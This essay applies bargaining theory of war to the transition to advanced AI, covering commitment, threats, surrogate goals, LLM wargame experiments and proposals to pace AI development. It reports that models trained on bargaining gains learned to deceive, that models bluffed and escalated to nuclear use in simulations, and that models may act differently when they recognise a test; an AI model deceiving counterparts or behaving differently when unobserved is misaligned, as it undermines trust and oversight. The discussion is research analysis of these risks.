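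Training could produce spite without anyone intending it. If developers keep only the system that scores highest against its rivals, a system can improve its chances by giving up 1 point to make a rival lose 3. Biologists have used similar reasoning to explain how spite could evolve. An AI system that learns from human behaviour might also misread it. Negotiators often wrongly assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and the system could mistake this error for a wish to harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* suggests choosing training environments that don't favour spite and developing methods that correct for such human errors.

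### How better commitments can make threats worse

Even if perfect commitment and disclosure would prevent most costly conflict, Clifton warns that partial improvement could be worse than none, because a system that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat.

Suppose A demands 30 from B and threatens to do 50 of damage if B refuses. A would lose 10 by carrying out the threat, so it would rather not do so once B has refused. B therefore has to judge how likely it is that A has committed itself to carrying out the threat. One in five Bs refuses every threat, perhaps to discourage future ones, and A can't tell which kind of B it faces. The others hand over the 30 if they would lose more on average by refusing.

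If B thinks there is a 50% chance that A has bound itself, B loses 25 on average by refusing. That is less than the 30 A demands, so no B gives in and A has no reason to make the threat. If better technology raises the chance to 70%, B loses 35 on average by refusing, and four in five Bs give in. A now expects to gain 22.6 from the threat. But in 14% of cases, A has bound itself and B refuses, so A carries out the threat and they lose 60 between them. The average combined loss rises from zero to 8.4.

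Making A's commitment certain raises the loss to 12. The loss disappears only if A can also see which opponents will refuse, because A would then leave them alone. With different numbers, a stronger commitment could reduce the loss. Clifton mentions that in some unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, more credible commitments could also increase the losses from conflict.

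### Harm to those outside the bargain

A threat works by endangering something its target cares about, which may be the welfare of others. Nuclear deterrence already depends on this, because a government that threatens an enemy's cities is threatening millions of people who take no part in the negotiations.

The bargaining model counts the suffering of third parties only so far as the negotiators care about it. In the last example, A lost 10 and B lost 50 if A carried out the threat. If the threat was to torture a million people, the calculation would include their suffering only through those two losses, and B's 50 might be a tiny fraction of it. Clifton's definition of costly conflict has the same limitation, since it compares outcomes only by the preferences of the parties to the conflict.

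Advanced AI could make the harm from threats far larger. Nobody knows whether simulated minds can suffer, but if they can, an AI system (A) with enough computing power might create vast numbers of them to threaten an opponent (B) that cared about them. Such a threat would have more influence on a more compassionate opponent. A does not want to cause the suffering and would prefer that B gave in. The suffering happens if B refuses and A has committed itself to carrying out the threat, whether because A misjudged B or because the two made incompatible commitments.

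One proposed safeguard is a surrogate goal. In Clifton's example, an AI system is designed to respond to threats to simulate clouds in the same way as threats against what its overseers really value. An opponent could then get just as much by threatening to simulate clouds, and carrying out that threat would waste some computing power but hurt nobody.

The system has to give in to threats about clouds exactly as readily as it would to threats against people. If it gave in less readily, its opponents would go back to threatening people, and if it gave in more readily, it would invite more threats. Opponents would have to know about the surrogate goal and believe the system has it, so this protection also depends on one AI system being able to show another how it will behave.

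## Do people and AI models in experiments fight for the reasons the theory gives?

Researchers test theories of war by paying people to play games with incentives similar to those in war. They have also put large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, into similar games and imaginary crises. The most useful experiments change one thing that should matter according to the theory and keep everything else the same. Many of the experiments on AI measure only how often a model attacks, which could have many causes.

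### Students facing a shift in power

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) turned Fearon's model of a coming power shift into a game for 72 students. In each round, player A offered player B a share of a prize worth $1. If B refused, each player lost 20 cents and a computer drew lots for the prize, which the winner then collected in every remaining round. B had a 70% chance of winning the draw in the first round but only 30% from the second round on, so refusing the first offer was like starting a preventive war.

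Half the students played a short game, with always a 30% chance of another round, and the others played a long game, with a 70% chance. In the short game, refusing at once is worth 80 cents to B on average, and A can match that by offering about 73 cents. In the long game, refusing is worth $2.13, while accepting is worth at most $1.56, even if A hands over the whole first prize, because A can exploit its strength in later rounds. If B cares only about average winnings, it should therefore accept 73 cents in the short game and refuse every offer in the long one.

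Each student played against 11 others, then against all of them again. In the second set of games, students in B's position refused first-round offers at the following rates.

| First-round offer to B | Refused in the short game | Refused in the long game |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 51% | 63% |
| 50 cents or more | 45% | 61% |
| 70 cents or more | 35% | 61% |
| Prediction for 73 cents or more | 0% | 100% |

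The difference is in the predicted direction, but the rates are far from those predicted. The students also seem to have needed practice, because they refused about 55% of offers in both games the first time they played. Some refusals in the short game made sense, since the average offer was only 63 cents. In the long game, students accepted about four in ten of the most generous offers, though they should have refused them all. They may have preferred a sure payment to a gamble.

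Both groups faced the same shift in power, so the experiment doesn't show how often students would have fought without one. The 20-cent cost was also a smaller share of the stakes in the long game (6% instead of 14%), which might itself have encouraged fighting.

A separate laboratory experiment isolated the commitment problem and found that the problem sharply increased conflict. When power was about to shift, adding private information made no significant difference. Private information may still cause conflict in other situations, since a player who already has a strong reason to fight may not need another. A case study of Japan's decisions before the Pacific War supported the laboratory results.

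### Would an AI model invade?

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had AI models run invented countries in a wargame. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated, suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and that in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These results were an early warning about relying on such models, but they don't show which obstacle, if any, prevented a settlement.

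*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) tests what affects a model's decision to go to war. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a leader deciding whether to invade another country and answered on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely). Chupilkin wrote five scenarios and varied seven facts in each, such as the odds of victory and the expected deaths. The model answered each of the 640 resulting versions 100 times.

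Strong domestic support raised the score by about 26 points, and good odds of victory raised it by about 23. None of the costs, which included deaths, economic damage and international condemnation, lowered it by more than 9 points. A closing window of opportunity, the factor most similar to a coming power shift, raised it by only about 1 point.

That doesn't necessarily count against the commitment explanation, because the scenarios didn't say what would happen after the window closed. The country might only miss a chance to gain something, rather than become weaker than its rival. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reacted much more strongly to a closing window, which raised its score by 19 points in the one scenario Chupilkin gave it. Oddly, better odds of victory lowered its score by about 8 points.

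The large effect of good odds isn't evidence against the theory either. In the bargaining model, a side with better odds can get a better deal, but here the other country couldn't offer one, so the only way to benefit from good odds was to invade.

### Striking first

Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) came closer to isolating a cause. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, and versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini) played against copies of themselves. In each round, every player either attacked or did nothing, and any attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking a peaceful opponent, second best if there was peace, third best in a mutual attack, and worst if it was attacked while doing nothing. These incentives resemble those in the earlier example of a surprise attack.

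Each model played 20 games in each of four versions.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war | Wars in which more than one player attacked at once |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% | 52% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% | 21% |
| Three players, unknown number of rounds | 81% | 78% |
| Two players, exactly ten rounds | 100% | 65% |

When players know which round is the last, they have no reason to hold back in it, because nothing comes afterwards. If both will attack in round ten whatever happens, they have no reason to hold back in round nine either, and the same argument applies all the way back to round one. Gemini wrote out this reasoning step by step. War began in the first round in 60 of the 80 games with a known end.

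Tingley's students fought more when they expected the game to last longer, whereas the models in the first-strike game fought most when they knew it would end. Both results fit the theory, because future rounds reward restraint in the first-strike game but give A more time to exploit B in Tingley's. Whether caring about the future makes peace easier therefore depends on what the sides can't promise each other.

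The nonbinding messages cut the share of games ending in war by about a third. Fearon's argument that such messages change nothing was about hidden strength, which played no part here. These players had to coordinate on either lasting peace or immediate attack, and talking can help with that. Their problem was partly miscoordination, which Clifton added to Fearon's list of explanations for war.

Chupilkin ranked the outcomes but gave them no values, so no one can calculate how many wars fully rational players would have fought. The players also couldn't offer each other a share of anything. Chupilkin suggests that later experiments study hidden information and shifting power.

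The models' training data also presumably includes explanations of this puzzle, so a model that attacks in round one may be repeating a textbook answer. It might not follow the same logic in a situation that looked less like a textbook example.

### Bargaining with secrets

Some experiments have AI models bargain under hidden information, though over trade rather than war. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models played buyers and sellers in a supply chain, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. In theory, a seller who makes the first offer should propose a choice of contracts that leads buyers with high demand to pick a different one from buyers with low demand, and talks should take 1.25 rounds on average.

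They took 2.98. Sellers who opened tended to propose about 60 units, roughly halfway between what the two kinds of buyer wanted. Some buyers also bluffed in the predicted direction. Judging by their written reasoning, high-demand buyers tried to pass as low-demand ones about 14% of the time, while low-demand buyers did the reverse about 1% of the time. But the delay came mainly from sellers using a rule of thumb, which a strictly rational account leaves out.

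Training can make the bluffing worse. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that models learned to deceive under several training set-ups when researchers rewarded them for their gains from bargaining, not for lying itself. A developer who wanted a good negotiator could therefore end up with one whose statements about its own position were unreliable, which would make hidden information harder to overcome.

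### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave models a much wider choice of actions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced an intended action and then chose its actual one, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for the battlefield). All-out nuclear war happened three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, but one of the simulation's random accidents replaced its choice with a more violent one. A theory of wars that both sides choose wouldn't explain those two cases.

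No model made a concession, although eight of the 30 options were concessions or forms of surrender. If AI systems really behaved this way, a range of deals better than war would do little to prevent it, because the losing side would never offer one. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than giving in, or that the models may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game could also be responsible, because every match ended with a winner and a loser, and conceding may only have brought a player closer to losing.

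GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its typical peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 450 meant using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. A side that expects to lose everything at a deadline has little reason to wait, like a declining side whose rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. But each deadline came with its own scenario, so Payne couldn't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

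Payne also wrote scenarios about a rising and a declining power. In every such game, the models considered acting before the balance of power shifted. But the scenario included a line saying that the opportunity might not come again, which weakens this support for the theory of preventive war. Claude cited that line as a reason to press its advantage. GPT-5.2 showed more restraint in its three games and lost them all. A better test would run the same crisis with and without a coming power shift, and let the model work out what the shift implied.

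### How much depends on the question

Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear escalation than Payne did. They asked eight models to recommend one of five responses to each of 76 crises, with different countries in the leading role. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. These single multiple-choice questions are very different from Payne's long contests against an opponent, and neither study measures how aggressive AI models are in general.

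Small changes to the prompt also affect how often models choose to escalate. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three chose them more often when the prompt added that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested five models on a dispute over Greenland, and wording that emphasised coercion raised the rate of escalation from 10.7% to 28.6%. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

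The models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in a random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions.

The models also had nothing to lose, whereas a student in Tingley's game lost real money by fighting. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) instructed models to treat their decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives. That may change what a model writes without giving it a stake in the outcome. Leading models can often recognise a test, so they might be more careful in a real crisis, or less restrained if they thought nobody was checking.

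### Leaders who take advice from AI

In Axios's *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that people already use such models to support decisions. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly predicts that AI will matter most through its effect on how people think about escalation, risk and bargaining. The experiments on models show what advice a leader might get, but not whether the leader would follow it.

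Fearon assumes that rational actors with the same information reach the same estimate, but two governments that gave the same model the same facts might get different advice. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. If five officials each ask it once, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them gets that recommendation. An official who already favoured a threat could also keep asking until the model recommended one, or stress in the prompt that the country's survival was at stake. Asking many times and reporting the full spread of answers would make the advice depend less on chance, but whoever wrote the prompt could still influence the answers.

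### Agents whose record misleads

The assumption of rational bargaining holds only loosely for AI agents that act on their own. Their behaviour often changes in the direction the theory predicts, but which model is playing can matter more than the incentives. In the basic first-strike game, Sonnet never attacked, while 87% of the other three models' games ended in war. Allowing messages lowered the overall rate of war by only 22.5 percentage points.

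Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 was usually restrained because OpenAI trained it on human ratings, which tend to favour harmless answers, and that a deadline could override this preference. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. In one game, Claude was close to victory with one turn left and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a full nuclear strike and won. A rival that has watched an agent for many turns can therefore still misjudge its willingness to fight if it has never seen the agent face defeat.

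## Does a fast or a slow transition make each cause worse?

Whether a fast or a slow transition is more dangerous depends on the cause of war. In Payne's simulated crises, a deadline made a usually restrained AI model aggressive. Governments would face similar time pressure in a fast transition, because a rival might gain a decisive advantage before they could negotiate. A slow transition would ease that pressure, but it would also give rivals longer to misjudge one another and to prepare an attack.

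### Hidden information

When AI improves quickly, intelligence about a rival goes out of date quickly. Suppose A's last reliable report on B is three months old, and A doesn't know whether B has advanced since. If progress would raise B's chance of winning a war by 40 percentage points over twenty years, three months of it adds half a point. If the same rise would take four months, three months adds 30 points.

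The earlier example of a single offer had a prize of 100 and a war cost of 10 for each side. A risks the tough offer, which only a weak B would accept, if it is confident enough that B is weak. If a weak B and a strong B differ by half a point, A has to be about 98% sure. If they differ by 30 points, A has to be only 40% sure. A is therefore much more likely to start a war by mistake in the second case, even though its spies are equally good in both.

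The opposing argument is that a fast transition gives everyone less time to make such mistakes. Sarah Kreps develops it in her 2025 chapter for Perry World House. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before advanced AI arrives, when states can't tell how capable their rivals are, what they intend or what would provoke them. States may assume the worst, build up their forces and alarm their rivals. Her precedent is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

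Kreps also expects advanced AI to reduce uncertainty once it exists. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. She imagines separate systems, built by governments and companies, that follow common rules for testing assumptions and reporting results, rather than one shared system under the United Nations. If rivals' systems made similar forecasts, their leaders would be less likely to misread each other.

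That would help with honest disagreement about the odds, but less with secrets. Two governments that put the same public facts into similar systems might get the same estimate. But each would still know things it had left out, and would have reason to supply misleading facts about itself. Kreps acknowledges that a state may also put itself at a disadvantage if it is open about its AI while its rival stays secretive.

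Her conclusion depends on two assumptions. One is that full advanced AI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long ambiguous period to shorten. The other is moderate transparency, meaning that rivals could see test results, the scale of training and some facts about each model, but not the designs or the training data. Without that transparency, each side might still misjudge its opponent after faster development, and the opponent would be more powerful.

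In the same collection, Miles Brundage considers speed itself the danger. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Companies racing to that point have reason to skimp on safety and security, and he thinks they already do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers often had only days or weeks with a new model, though two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

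Brundage also worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to one another so fast that a conflict escalates before people understand it. He compares it to the "flash crash" of 2010, when stock prices collapsed within minutes. Such a war would be closer to an accident than to a failed bargain, so it lies mostly outside Fearon's account. But leaders would also lose the time they have used in past crises to talk and find out what the other side would accept.

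Both writers draw on the Cold War, which gives each of them some support. The long period of uncertainty was dangerous, as Kreps says, but during it the superpowers also worked out the ideas, contacts and agreements that later made their rivalry more stable. Brundage points out that they set up a nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them. A shorter period would have left less time both for crises and for learning from them.

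Whether a faster transition lowers the total risk of war depends on how much it raises the risk in each year. If an ambiguous period lasts twenty years with a 2% chance of war each year, the total risk is about 33%. If faster development cuts the period to two years, the total falls to 19% with a yearly risk of 10%, but rises to 44% with a yearly risk of 25%. The break-even point is about 18% a year, nine times the original risk. Nobody has a good estimate of the yearly risk in either a slow or a fast transition.

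Recent events fit Brundage's timetable better than Kreps's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. If the ambiguous period is likely to be short anyway, there is less to gain by shortening it further. Kreps's argument still counts against a slowdown in which rivals learn nothing more about each other's progress.

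### Power shifts

The case for a slow transition is clearest for commitment problems caused by a shift in power. In the earlier yearly example, the declining side, B, attacked because A's chance of winning was about to jump from 50% to 90%, and nothing A could hand over beforehand would make up for what B stood to lose. Now suppose A's chance rises by five percentage points a year for eight years instead. As before, the prize yields 1 a year, each side values a payoff next year at 0.9 times the same payoff this year, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.5.

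War is worth 4.5 to B this year and would be worth 4 next year. Waiting a year to attack is therefore worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to B today, so A must give B another 0.9 this year to match the value of attacking now. That is 90% of the year's prize, which A is able to give. In the second year, war is worth 4 to B and would be worth 3.5 a year later, so A must give B 4 − 3.15 = 0.85. B's share falls by five percentage points each year until it reaches 55% in the eighth year, and after that B gets 5% every year.

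The whole arrangement is worth 5.5 to A, more than the 4.5 it would get from war now. Neither side has to trust the other's long-term promises. A pays each year because B would otherwise attack, and B accepts because the payment plus what it can still get next year is worth as much as fighting.

The next table shows how long the climb has to take.

| Length of the climb | Rise each year | What A must give B in the first year | Result |
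|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40 points | 4.05 | War |
| 2 years | 20 points | 2.25 | War |
| 4 years | 10 points | 1.35 | War |
| 6 years | 6.7 points | 1.05 | War |
| 7 years | 5.7 points | 0.96 | Peace |
| 8 years | 5 points | 0.90 | Peace |

A can't give B more than 1, the whole prize for the year, so a rise spread over four years still leads to war. War is hardest to prevent in the first year, when B is strongest and has the most to gain by fighting. If A rises evenly and can offer B enough to prevent war in the first year, it can do so in every later year.

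Negotiating more often does not make up for a fast transition. If the eight steps took eight months, with a new round of bargaining every month, A would have to give B about 0.54 in the first month, but a month's prize is worth only about 0.09. Even daily meetings would not solve the problem, because the prize would not yield enough before A became dominant.

There is some evidence that governments care how quickly power shifts. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* contrasts the growth of the Japanese and German economies in the 1980s with Iran's nuclear programme. Japan and Germany were catching up with the United States gradually and chose not to build powerful militaries, and the United States never treated them as security threats. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, but a nuclear weapon would suddenly have protected it from invasion.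 Japan and Germany were also American allies with American troops on their soil, so pace may not fully explain the difference.

### When a slow rise still leads to war

The eight-year result depends on how much the sides care about the future. If each side valued next year 99% as much as this one, with everything else unchanged, the climb from 50% to 90% would have to take almost 80 years. Patient governments lose more from a permanent decline, and a few good years do little to make up for it.

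*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2015) proves that even when neither side has secrets, relatively slow shifts in power can cause preventive war if they continue for long enough. Powell's condition compares the surplus from peace with the shift in a single period. Krainin's condition is more general because it covers shifts over any number of periods, so it identifies wars that Powell's would miss.

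Small yearly shifts in power can add up to a reason for war. Suppose the sides are patient enough that the prize is worth 100 in total, and war would cost each of them 5. The odds are even today, so B expects 45 from attacking. A's chance of winning will rise by 1.6 points a year for ten years, to 66%, and then stay there. Even if B can set the terms and takes the entire prize for those ten years, that is worth only 9.6 today. After that, A can secure 66 − 5 = 61 by force, so it will leave B no more than 39, worth 35.3 today. B's best possible peace is therefore worth 44.8, slightly less than the 45 it expects from attacking now.

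A single jump of ten points in one year would still have allowed a deal, but the ten-year rise doesn't, even though no single year of it looks alarming. The total shift therefore matters more to patient governments than its speed. A slow transition to advanced AI could still be dangerous if it ended in one side's permanent dominance.

Krainin also finds that a shift in power may cause war only after a delay. Suppose A and B have even odds of winning a war this year and next, and then A's chance jumps to 90%. B has no reason to attack this year, because it can accept a settlement now and attack next year, while the odds are still even. A rival might tolerate years of steady progress in AI and attack only when it thinks much faster progress is close, so its past tolerance would be weak evidence about what it will do next.

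A slow rise also gives the declining side more time to recruit spies, map data centres and plan sabotage. Suppose B has a 30% chance each year of discovering a secret build-up. A one-year build-up then has a 70% chance of escaping notice, while an eight-year build-up has only about a 6% chance. The higher risk of discovery could deter A from starting, as in Debs and Monteiro's peaceful case, but B could also discover a programme that A has already begun and is unwilling to stop.

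At the other extreme, a transition might be over before anyone could respond. If B needs three months to notice the change, decide to attack and prepare, but A becomes dominant in two months, B's attack will come too late. There may then be no war, but only because B can no longer resist, and what happens to B will depend on A's goodwill.

A sudden rise in A's power avoids war only if B doesn't expect it. A government that knows it will get no warning must act on a forecast, and may attack before the rise begins. In the earlier example, a 14% chance that A would gain a decisive advantage next year was enough to make B attack if war would do B little harm.

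In this model, an intermediate pace is the most dangerous, because a rival has time to attack but not to receive enough compensation. With the numbers used here, this range runs from a few months to almost seven years. The exact limits mean little because they depend heavily on the discount rate and the cost of war, but most of the transitions that people now discuss would fall within them.

### Stakes that only one side can have

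A fast transition is more likely to leave a single winner. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November 2026 that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the leader is nine months ahead and the step to superintelligence takes three months, the leader will finish before its follower starts. If the step takes ten years, a nine-month lead will be less than a tenth of it. Several countries would then have something to bargain with, and dividing power among them would mean recognising what each already had.

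However, a fast transition might not concentrate power. The philosopher Vinding argues in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that even very rapid growth could be spread over many AI systems, as it is in an economy. That might happen if important discoveries leaked quickly or progress depended on many companies. Slow progress could also concentrate power, because a leader with more computing resources could turn a small lead into a large one over several years.

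A slow transition can also make it harder to bargain over a decisive advantage. Forethought's argument for sharing holds only while either side could still lose, and in a ten-year race it may be clear by the sixth year who will win. In a very fast race, the sides may remain unsure almost until the end, but they have hardly any time to negotiate.

When there are several powerful actors, two of them may gain by attacking a third, as in Jackson and Morelli's example. A single dominant power would have no rival left to fight, but the others might fight to stop it from becoming dominant.

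### Being able to make a binding deal

Human governments need time to set up ways to verify promises about AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous AI progress while keeping today's safe uses. Verification is central to their proposal because the parties don't trust each other. Inspectors, monitoring equipment and legal arrangements would be very unlikely to be ready if the transition took only a few months.

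But time can also undermine verification. As algorithms improve, a chip limit that covers every dangerous project today might miss many in five years. This is one reason to restrict research as well as the size of training runs, as Scher and colleagues propose, although research is much harder to monitor.

Clifton warns that AI systems bargaining for themselves may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect one another's copies or build a joint successor. Until then, they might be no better than people at revealing secrets and keeping promises.

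Clifton associates this danger with a slow transition involving several AI systems. If the first ability arrives in year two and the second in year six, then for four years powerful systems can fight but can't make the best kinds of deal. In a very fast transition, the gap might last only weeks. This argument resembles Kreps's about governments and has the same difficulty, which is that the risk per week might be much higher.

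Clifton's other concern is that AI systems may be able to make themselves easier to verify but choose not to, because the work is slow and a rival would gain on them in the meantime. A fast transition makes this much worse. Suppose two systems are bargaining over 100. If both first rebuild themselves so that each can check the other's promises, they settle on 50 each. If either stays opaque, the risk of conflict lowers each system's expected share to 40. Rebuilding takes a year, and if only one system rebuilds, it loses a further amount L to its rival.

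If its rival rebuilds, a system gets 50 by rebuilding too and 40 + L by staying opaque. If its rival stays opaque, the system gets 40 − L by rebuilding and 40 by staying opaque. Rebuilding is then the better choice when the chance that the rival will rebuild is above L/10.

| What a system loses by rebuilding alone (L) | Confidence it needs that its rival will rebuild |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20% |
| 5 | 50% |
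| 8 | 80% |
| More than 10 | Even certainty is not enough |

L is roughly how much bargaining strength can change in the year that rebuilding takes, so it is small in a slow transition and large in a fast one. When L is above 10, each system does better by staying opaque whatever the other does, and both end up with 40 instead of 50. If rebuilding took a week instead of a year, L might be small enough for both systems to rebuild even in a fast transition, so research that made rebuilding quicker could help whether the transition is fast or slow.

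People could also use extra time to influence how AI systems bargain. Clifton suggests writing instructions telling the humans who oversee AI which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage. People wouldn't have to solve every problem in bargaining theory if early systems were cautious enough to avoid disastrous commitments and could improve their own methods later. A system that had bound itself to a reckless demand might not be able to benefit from what it learned afterwards.

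The arguments so far point in both directions for every cause.

| Cause | How a fast transition can make it worse | How a slow transition can make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Reports go out of date, and weak and strong rivals differ more | Rivals have more years in which to misjudge each other |
| Power shifts | The rising side can't pay enough before it dominates | Small shifts add up, and rivals have time to prepare attacks |
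| Indivisible stakes | One side may win everything | A likely winner may emerge before the sides agree to share |
| Inability to commit | Nobody has time to build ways of checking promises | AI systems may spend longer able to fight but unable to bind themselves |

The argument for a slow transition is strong for power shifts if the transition takes many years and leaves no one permanently dominant. It is weaker for hidden information, and depends on whether the sides use the extra time to learn about each other.

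### Slowing together and slowing alone

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about slowing AI development. The signatories wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, points out that they were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no single lab could risk slowing down alone.

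A joint slowdown and a slowdown by the leader alone affect the causes of war differently. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China. If both countries slow down equally, the United States stays ahead and power shifts more gradually, which gives them more time to adjust their terms. If the United States alone stops for a year while China continues at full speed, China ends up three months ahead. China would then have less reason to fear an American advantage, but the United States would see a rising rival and have a motive for preventive attack instead.

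A short American slowdown would be less drastic. It would use up part of the lead, which could reassure China without putting it ahead. If China doesn't slow down too, the United States can delay its progress by at most the length of its lead, roughly six to twelve months, without losing first place.

Amodei's September essay sets out three steps for slowing AI progress. AI companies would first give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, so that others could verify promises to slow down. Anthropic committed to this step alone. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce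 the risk of a disaster, if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

A second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), was more specific. It rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because a pause might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. Among other measures, it proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help develop the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

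Forecasters expect these measures to gain much less than a year. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses that group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
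|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay has an effect of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The resulting delays are short partly because research continues in the meantime. Gould and Bostock explain that a company that has to wait before using its newest model can keep using its previous one, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same underlying model, so a mistake in it would affect both.

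In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic is offering to slow down to about 85.

In the bargaining model, these delays are too short to do much about preventive war. If A's chance of winning would rise by 40 percentage points in one year, spreading the rise over sixteen months still means 30 points in the first year. A would have to give B more than three times that year's prize to prevent an attack. The waiting period would not make a fast transition slow, but it could still be worthwhile as a safety measure, and companies would learn how to run one.

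A year or two would also be longer than the American lead over China. To slow down for that long, the United States would have to persuade China to slow down as well or accept losing the lead. Amodei wants talks with China on AI safety and continued export controls on chips. The controls might slow China enough for the United States to slow down too, but they could also make China more afraid of falling behind for good.

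Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowing down, and therefore an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume research but go as slowly as possible without losing to China. He and Amodei disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe, and so about whether a slowdown in the United States alone could be enough.

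A short pause in research probably wouldn't convince China, because an aggressive leader would lose almost nothing by delaying a few days. Patell and Guest doubt sunk costs for the same reason. A long pause would give up some of the advantage itself, so it would be more informative, especially if Chinese observers could confirm that research had stopped.

Rules that delay a model's release but not its development could worsen the problem of hidden information. According to Fortune (2026), US export controls led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. If a company can keep developing a model that outsiders can't use, its progress looks slower to a rival than it is. Placing independent evaluators inside the companies would help only if foreign governments believed their reports.

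The most ambitious plan would slow the transition by years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research. It also wants AI companies to be more open and power to be spread over more companies and countries. In the yearly example, if A climbed from 50% to 90% over fourteen years, the shift would be gradual enough for peace, and A would have to give B about 71% of the first year's prize. Even that would be too fast for more patient governments, so spreading power may matter as much as the delay, because it makes the total shift smaller.

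### Pace and the risk of extreme suffering

Some writers judge the pace of AI mainly by how much suffering it might cause. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* describes moral views that mainly aim to reduce bad things, such as suffering, inequality or the violation of people's preferences. On these views, a transition that made war less likely could still be worse if the remaining conflicts involved threats to create vast numbers of suffering minds.

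Brian Tomasik (2015) argues in *Differential intellectual progress as a positive-sum project* that fast technological development may produce extremely powerful tools before society has worked out how to use them well. People who want to reduce suffering may therefore want to ease the race for AI. Developers would then take fewer risks and have more time to plan how to avoid suffering in the AI's own computations. Tomasik thinks people with many different values could share this goal.

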